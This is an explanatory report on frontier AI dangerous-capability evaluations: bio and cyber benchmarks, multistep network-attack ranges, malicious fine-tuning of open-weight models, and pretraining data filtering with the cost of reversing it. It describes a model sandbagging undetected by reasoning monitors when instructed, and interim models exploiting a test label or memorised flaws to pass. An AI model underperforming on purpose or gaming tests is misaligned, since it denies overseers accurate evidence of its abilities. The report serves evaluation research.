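In some tests, the model acts as an agent that can run programs, search the web and work through a task in many steps. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks, including writing code that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. GPT-5.5, like other leading models, beat the median expert on the benchmark, though it sometimes made simple mistakes, such as indenting a line of code wrongly. Another SecureBio test, ABLE, has nine tasks in which the model uses specialised biological AI tools to design proteins. GPT-5.5 refused so many of them that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

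On six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from the papers that describe them, the version of Astra without refusal training reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scored almost the same, 0.728 and 0.726, on a test of getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Astra produced the first answer to earn full marks on that test, but SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice. Agent tests in biology thus measure the computing part of the work much better than the physical part.

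SecureBio also had three of its scientists talk to GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. In one conversation, they gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those of a follow-up study that had not yet been published. A single conversation is weak evidence about how often the model does this, but it suggests an ability to plan research that a multiple-choice test would not measure.

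### The 32-step network attack

In computer security, testers can come much closer to the prohibited task, because they can build their own network and let a model attack it. The UK's AISI calls these practice networks cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on this range, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

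Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, up from two in an earlier AISI report, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises.

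UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same attack shortly before the planned release of its weights. It averaged 17 steps and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model of the month before, averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's nine incomplete attempts averaged about 15 steps. The same calculation for the first version of Mythos Preview gives about 18 steps for its seven incomplete attempts. The two models' failed attempts therefore ended at similar points, and much of the difference between the models comes from how often they completed the attack.

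Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in ten runs from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent, and for six in ten from 26 to 88 per cent. GPT-5.5's improvement from two completions to three could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3's single completion does show that the model can complete an attack on a network of this kind.

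The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model made partial progress on many of them but never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. A model can therefore complete a long attack through a weakly defended network and still be unable to write the hardest kind of exploit.

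The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. It has a built-in route to the end, no defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty affects how to interpret the success rate, because a model that fails nine times on the range can try a tenth time. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. On a defended network, the first failure might alert people who could stop further attempts. The institutes therefore limit their claim about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access.

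*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that Astra could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed.

### Why the true ability may be higher

A model can score below its ability for many reasons, so testers usually treat a score as a lower bound on that ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing the score closer to what the model can do.

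Refusals are the easiest cause to see but are hard to correct for. Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly. The number rises to 54 if OpenAI counts refusals and evasive answers as correct, so there were 16 of these. Astra therefore scores 63 per cent if they count as wrong and 90 per cent if they count as right. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests, gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. The experts' mark is 80 per cent, so whether the model passes depends on how refusals are counted.

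None of the three ways to score refusals is fully satisfactory. Counting them as right gives the model credit for answers it may not have known. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that refuses often, because the questions it does answer may be easier. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong leaves out any help the model gives after refusing. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that contained much of the answer.

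A helpful-only model avoids most of this. OpenAI tested one on the stand-in tasks for protein and virus research, and its scores were close to the ordinary model's. It did slightly better at predicting the coronavirus measurements (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse on a human protein called SHP2 (0.35 against 0.40), so refusals do not explain why Astra fell short of the pass marks. Testers can also fine-tune a model as an attacker would, which costs more and can raise the score further.

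The amount of computation a test allows can affect the result more than refusals do. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. On every attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit and all six without it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so nobody knows how far it would have got with more. AISI also uses simple scaffolding. It made no special effort to tune this for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability.

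A model's score does not show why it got stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. The distinction matters for forecasting misuse, because better scaffolding could fix the second problem fairly easily. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on the industrial range, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office-network sections, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment.

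A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning did not catch it. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does make a low score with innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of inability.

The lower-bound rule holds only if the model succeeded by using the skill under test, and sometimes it did not. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks that figure may be inflated. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorised. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of flaws disclosed after its training data ended, so memorisation cannot account for the whole result. In a protein test that OpenAI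 has now retired, some interim versions of the model inferred from a label in the test software that only one answer was right.

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right that a model's failure on a single test does not show it is safe. But repeated failure by a helpful-only model with good tools and a large budget is better evidence of safety than he allows, although the model might still succeed with methods the testers did not think of.

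### A statistical rule for uplift

A high score does not show how much the model helps beyond an internet search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when that difference is large enough to matter. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried the rule on a pre-release model with 527 people who had little scientific training. The participants wrote plans for fictional attacks, and nobody carried them out.

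One group planned with internet search only. A second group had the model from the start. The third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on the next. Experts then scored the plans on measures such as accuracy and completeness, without knowing which plans had involved the model. The design measures the model's effect both on writing a plan from scratch and on improving an existing one.

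The model provides "material uplift" if, on at least one measure, both comparisons meet two conditions:

- The difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons so that a long list of measures does not produce a positive result by chance.
- The difference is at least 10 per cent of the measure's range, for example one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

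The overall finding is uplift only if the model also gives expert-level instruction often enough, offers practical rather than general guidance, and produces plans that experts think are likely enough to succeed.

An example with partly invented figures shows how strict this rule is. In the chemical part of the study, 45 people had the model from the start and 92 planned without it. Suppose the model truly raises completeness by exactly one point out of ten, individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of two points, and the correction covers 20 comparisons. The result must then reach a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/45 + 1/92), or about 0.36 points, and significance at that level takes about three standard errors, or 1.1 points. Only about four studies in ten would find a difference that large. The other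 six would miss an effect that the rule defines as material, and even a significant result would still have to pass the second comparison. Uplift could show up on any of the measures, which improves the chance of detecting it somewhat. Even so, "no material uplift" under this rule means that the study did not find a large effect, and a smaller study would be even less likely to find one.

The requirement that both comparisons agree is harder to defend, because an attacker starting from nothing gains from a model that writes good plans, whether or not it is also good at improving existing ones. Gupta and colleagues use the requirement to be confident that an improvement is more than noise. But in at least one field, their two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so the two abilities can diverge. Judging the two kinds of help separately would lose less information.

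Only the radiological part of the study met the rule. The paper's results list material uplift there, but its discussion describes a significant effect only for plans written from scratch, which would not be enough under the rule as stated. In the chemical part, experts rated 69 per cent of the model-assisted cases as expert-level instruction, the highest share in any field. The study still found no material uplift there, apparently because participants with a search engine did nearly as well.

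Amazon added safety training and stronger content filters after the radiological finding, and the model then stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test. This result is better evidence about the product than about the model's underlying ability.

Readers can weigh such results only if developers report how they got them. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, the STREAM team found that no developer's report on a model met all of the standard's criteria. A difference in even one basic test setting can make two scores impossible to compare. SecureBio could not say whether GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 at refusing harmful requests, because it had tested the older model with its safety filters on and the newer one with them off.

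## How much can determined fine-tuning add?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so testers have to consider more than their own settings. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how retraining changed the score of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on long written questions about creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had retrained scored higher than experts, who score about 20 per cent.

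Users can remove other safeguards besides refusals. A developer may supply an open-weight model with filters that block harmful questions and answers, but users can easily switch these off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Fine-tuning can also add harmful skills, and even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues want developers to test models under "tampering", which covers fine-tuning and other changes to the model itself. They warn that without such tests, developers may miss harmful abilities and have a reason to add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation but fail soon after release.

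### An adversary with OpenAI's tools

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to do what an attacker might do with the model after release, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect material on a dangerous subject and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build an equally good model from scratch.

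Lack of money alone may not stop this adversary from building one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model's training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. That figure excludes the staff, data and failed experiments behind a successful run, so lack of expertise is probably the larger obstacle.

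The team wanted to make the model comply with requests it had learned to refuse and to make it better at dangerous subjects. For both, they used further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. For biology the model used a web browser, and for computer security it mainly used a terminal, a text window for running commands. The team used OpenAI's own training system, and few outsiders have anything comparable. Assembling some of the biology material also took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The team published only an outline of the method and kept the retrained models private.

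OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High", its own capability threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had already placed below High. To see whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do, it also compared gpt-oss-120b with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

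### Biology

Compliance was the easier goal to achieve. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general abilities. The table shows the fully retrained model's results on OpenAI's four internal biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with experts | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | Below the experts' most common answers (80%) | Level with Kimi K2 |
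| ProtocolQA | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Below an expert at the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Clearly above all three |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the experts (about 20%) | Within the margin of error of all three |

The model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave it extra training on this task, but it still did worse than the median expert. Its one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. In the model card, which covers the release version rather than the nearly finished one in the paper, o3 comes first on that test too.

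SecureBio ran four of its own tests with OpenAI, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On average, the retrained gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The virology test used only the 101 questions without images, because gpt-oss-120b cannot process them. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and questioned it manually. Overall, according to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the retrained model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

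Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. People with far less than a million dollars could do both, although OpenAI also trained its model to use the browser better. Further training on biology seems to have added less.

More computation at the time of use did not help either. Majority voting, in which many copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer wins, did not improve scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model gives most of the time.

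### Computer security

For computer security, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded. The retrained model did slightly better than the original on the professional set, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3.

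OpenAI also had five practice networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

The gains from biology did not carry over to the security tasks, because the original model had never refused them and browsing was little use. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing helped only 4 per cent of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more practice at hacking changed little, because the model already had a great deal of general training on long tasks. Training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and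 letting it choose between several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the team fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges the model solves within k attempts, p is its chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how much the model repeats the same mistakes across attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that each extra attempt adds less. Suppose p is 5 per cent. An attacker would need about 27 independent attempts to reach a pass@k of 75 per cent, but about 730 attempts if α were 0.5.

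For the real model, Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75 per cent of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group could pay for that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on its own computers, as Anthropic did with its thousand runs on OpenBSD. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the intruder.

### Did the release add little?

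Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This argument from marginal risk contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison was unequal because OpenAI retrained its own model and gave it a browser, but did not retrain the three rivals or give them a browser on the internal tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. They argue that it makes their conclusion safer, because a rival that keeps up without retraining or a browser would do at least as well with them. That argument is convincing for the tests on which a rival did keep up, but it doesn't apply to TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss-120b was ahead even before the malicious fine-tuning.

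Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to retrain may help more people even if it contains no more knowledge than other models. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning and running among the things their scores do not measure.

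OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss-120b would have looked like a bigger advance over other open-weight models if OpenAI had finished its work earlier. SecureBio found it generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available for the purpose at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI then found that they were competitive with its retrained model.

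The same thing has since happened in computer security. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. A developer whose model scored 30 per cent would have advanced the open-weight frontier before Kimi K3, but could have called the same model harmless by comparison afterwards.

Small steps can also add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 60 points on some test and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release beats the last by 3 points, the seventh reaches 61, and all seven developers can truthfully report that they added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk, as OpenAI did by testing against its High threshold. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a single decision, since withholding a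 model does little good if people can download an equally capable one, but if every developer relies on it alone, nothing limits how capable open-weight models can become.

### The developer as judge

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release the model, but it asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

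Their criticism improved the study. For example, METR (2025) asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which showed that an earlier version of the test had overstated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran every model. It also followed METR's advice to add practice material closer to ProtocolQA.

However, METR could only recommend changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Its nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over its public account. METR says its conclusions did not change, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

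The main disagreement was over what counts as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The thresholds matter because o3, the model used for comparison, had been close to High. When METR reviewed the plans, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The reviewers recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. That decision looks sounder given that o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, a new test. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check that gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on most tests,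 but not how far either model was from High.

### The adversary of later years

OpenAI made its estimate with the tools of August 2025, but the weights will stay in circulation. Casper and colleagues put monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 3 million. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the skill needed to fine-tune a model is a fragile barrier, because AI companies are trying to build agents that can do such engineering themselves. If that is right, an attacker who could not have carried out OpenAI's experiment in 2025 may later be able to have an agent do much of it.

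Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own attempt may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, and someone might gain more by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They expected no dramatic change from extra training because gpt-oss-120b had already had so much. This is a good reason to doubt that more of the same would help, but a weaker reason to dismiss better scaffolding, which might reduce poor time management and giving up early.

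The study also left out anyone with more resources than its adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, even with no harmful intent, could retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the weights for others to build on.

An attacker in 2026 has less reason to use gpt-oss-120b, because newer open-weight models are more capable before any fine-tuning. Someone could probably get more out of gpt-oss-120b now than when OpenAI tested it, but it probably adds less to what an attacker could do with other available models.

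### Who has repeated the exercise?

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. No common rule requires such tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the developer alone decides.

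The American company Thinking Machines has since repeated part of the exercise with its open-weight model Inkling, released on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its CBRN weapons and hacking tests on them. The compliant versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out its CBRN and hacking abilities.

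The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only training for compliance. It does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI also tried to do, and it gives no scores for the compliant versions. The omission may matter little if Inkling resembles gpt-oss-120b, whose largest gains in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser. But that result comes from one model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. A model with less might gain more from training in biology.

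Thinking Machines also relied on marginal risk, reasoning that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects. It said that not advancing the frontier is important but not enough, and that it had also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

For stronger models, it suggests an intermediate stage in which customers can fine-tune a model on their own data while the model stays on the company's computers. The company could monitor what customers did and withdraw access if necessary. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. But the arrangement would let a developer see what outsiders can add to a model while the developer can still withdraw access.

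## Can the capability be left out of a model, and what does it cost to put back?

Refusal training only hides dangerous knowledge in a model, so a developer who plans to publish the weights might do better to leave that knowledge out from the start, or at least make it expensive to add.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reviewed the usual ways of forbidding misuse and found gaps in all of them. Export controls on processors hinder training a large model but not adapting a finished one. Licences work only against people whom the developer can find and take to court. Meta gave its Llama model only to applicants who accepted its terms, but the weights leaked. Henderson and colleagues therefore assume that weights will eventually become public. They propose training models so that adapting them to a harmful task takes more data or computation, while ordinary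 adaptation stays easy. Ideally, it would be cheaper for an attacker to train a new model from scratch.

One experiment trained a small language model against simulated attempts to adapt it. The model could still be trained to identify people's professions, but attempts to train it to identify their gender largely failed. The experiment was modest, but comparing the cost of restoring an ability with the cost of a new model is a useful yardstick for later work.

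Most attempts to weaken an ability have been made after training, because that takes little compute. But the knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and a little fine-tuning often restores the ability. Data filtering removes the dangerous material before training starts, so to recover the ability an attacker has to do the work of teaching the model the subject.

### A language model without dangerous biology

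O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how strictly the team had removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and set aside any that contained at least two, about 8 per cent of the main training data. The strict version of the filter discarded all of these documents. A gentler version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a small language model to check the set-aside documents and restore those classified as harmless. The keyword list is crude and includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "antimicrobial surfaces". On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but more than half of the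 documents it flagged were harmless.

Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83 per cent to the FLOP used in training. Its share of machine time looks larger, since filtering took about 2,900 processor-hours (a day and a half on 80 processors) and training one model took about 15,600. The keyword search probably explains much of the difference between the two shares, because O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their FLOP count. A developer can also filter a collection once and train many models on it.

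| Model | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the biothreat questions, which come from the WMDP test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full version of that test, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were not shown.

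Filtering did little damage to the model's other abilities on the general tests. The gentler filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't evidence that filtering improves a model. A more serious limitation is that even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it scored about 50 per cent on the full WMDP biology test, and today's leading models have far more of this knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove a modest amount of factual knowledge from a fairly weak model.

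The team then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models were resistant to this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Harmless fine-tuning showed even more clearly the difference between hiding dangerous knowledge and never teaching it. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that taught no dangerous biology, the circuit-broken model quickly regained its dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve because they had nothing to recover.

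O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, because they thought this would make a model harder to correct than simply leaving the knowledge out. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology helped the models guess better.

### Protein models without viruses

Data filtering is already common in specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in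 viral proteins and only slightly worse on other proteins. The paper also notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes improved some of its abilities, but that nobody can tell how much of the loss this reversed without knowing how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap for another family of protein models by training filtered and unfiltered versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models treat a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn by predicting hidden letters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8 per cent of the data. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up less than 1 per cent.

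Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on those proteins more in larger models, because larger models learn more from viral data. In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect, and the ranking is scored against laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23.

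The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models handled best. In the influenza family, the largest model's agreement with the measurements fell by only 0.018. Filtering can't remove much where the unfiltered model had learned little. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't measure whether a model could help someone cause harm.

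They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP), which they price at $47 to $79. Fine-tuning slightly worsened performance on other proteins, but the decline was less than a tenth of the loss on viral proteins that it repaired.

### From tokens to dollars

Anyone can check this estimate with a rule of thumb for training computation:

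FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs roughly six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. The largest protein model has 3 billion parameters, and the longest fine-tuning run used 1.31 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 by both numbers gives about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 24 exaFLOP.

Nvidia's H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, but real programs use only part of that capacity. Maiwald and colleagues assume 34 per cent, or about 1.2 exaFLOP an hour. At that rate the run takes about 20 hours and, at $4 an hour, costs about $79. The lower figure of $47 corresponds to about 0.79 billion tokens. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning, and it recovered somewhere between the last two.

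The same method works for the 6.9-billion-parameter language model in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens.

| Model | Tokens | ExaFLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, lower estimate | 0.79 billion | 14 | 12 | $47 |
| Protein model, upper estimate | 1.31 billion | 24 | 20 | $79 |
| Language model | 0.305 billion | 13 | 10 | $42 |

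Maiwald and colleagues used another method to estimate the cost for the language model at less than $100, and the two methods agree fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, so they allow about 10 processor-hours for one full run, or $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If each run had taken 17 hours, it would have cost $170, but the processors would have run at only about a tenth of their capacity, which seems unlikely.

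It is less certain how much of the lost performance $42 restores. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to restore it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount of fine-tuning their models resisted. If the models had not fully recovered by that point, full recovery would cost more. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

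Training the language model from scratch would cost about $62,000 (15,600 processor-hours at $4 an hour), roughly 1,500 times as much as the fine-tuning run. So filtering falls far short of the ideal described by Henderson and colleagues, in which an attacker would rather train a new model than fine-tune the filtered one.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove language models' ability in medicine while keeping their ability in biology. They used medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

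Most filters discard whole documents, but a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English pages that quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version they replaced each medical token with a blank, so a page about farming could stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were discarded. Its scores on medical exams were close to chance, but it showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. It also learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered model, which eases the worry that a model without medical knowledge would not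 recognise questions it should refuse.

The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the filtered model is before anyone fine-tunes it, not how much work it takes to restore the capability. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the training, because the model has already learned English, chemistry and general biology and lacks only the material that was filtered out. In the fine-tuning tests, the model trained with blanked tokens needed roughly nine times as many tokens to catch up as the one trained with whole documents removed. If the same ratio held for the model in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering by token would raise the recovery cost from $42 to less than $400.

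Rathi and Radford agree with Maiwald and colleagues that larger models lose more from filtering, but the two groups seem to disagree about how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share.

Much of the conflict may come from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave models data in proportion to their size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters needs 20 million tokens to recover the capability, and one with a billion parameters needs 60 million. If their original training used 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, the tokens needed for recovery fall from 1 per cent of the original training data for the smaller model to 0.3 per cent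 for the larger. If both had trained on 20 billion, the share would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The example is artificial, since a small model that trained for longer would probably have more to recover, but it shows that both findings could be right. The teams also studied different kinds of model, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

The evidence for a rising share is also weaker at the largest model size. The published FLOP counts imply that the protein model with 150 million parameters needed roughly 0.3 billion tokens to recover, and the one with 650 million needed about a billion. The largest needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion, so it may have needed no more than the 650-million-parameter model.

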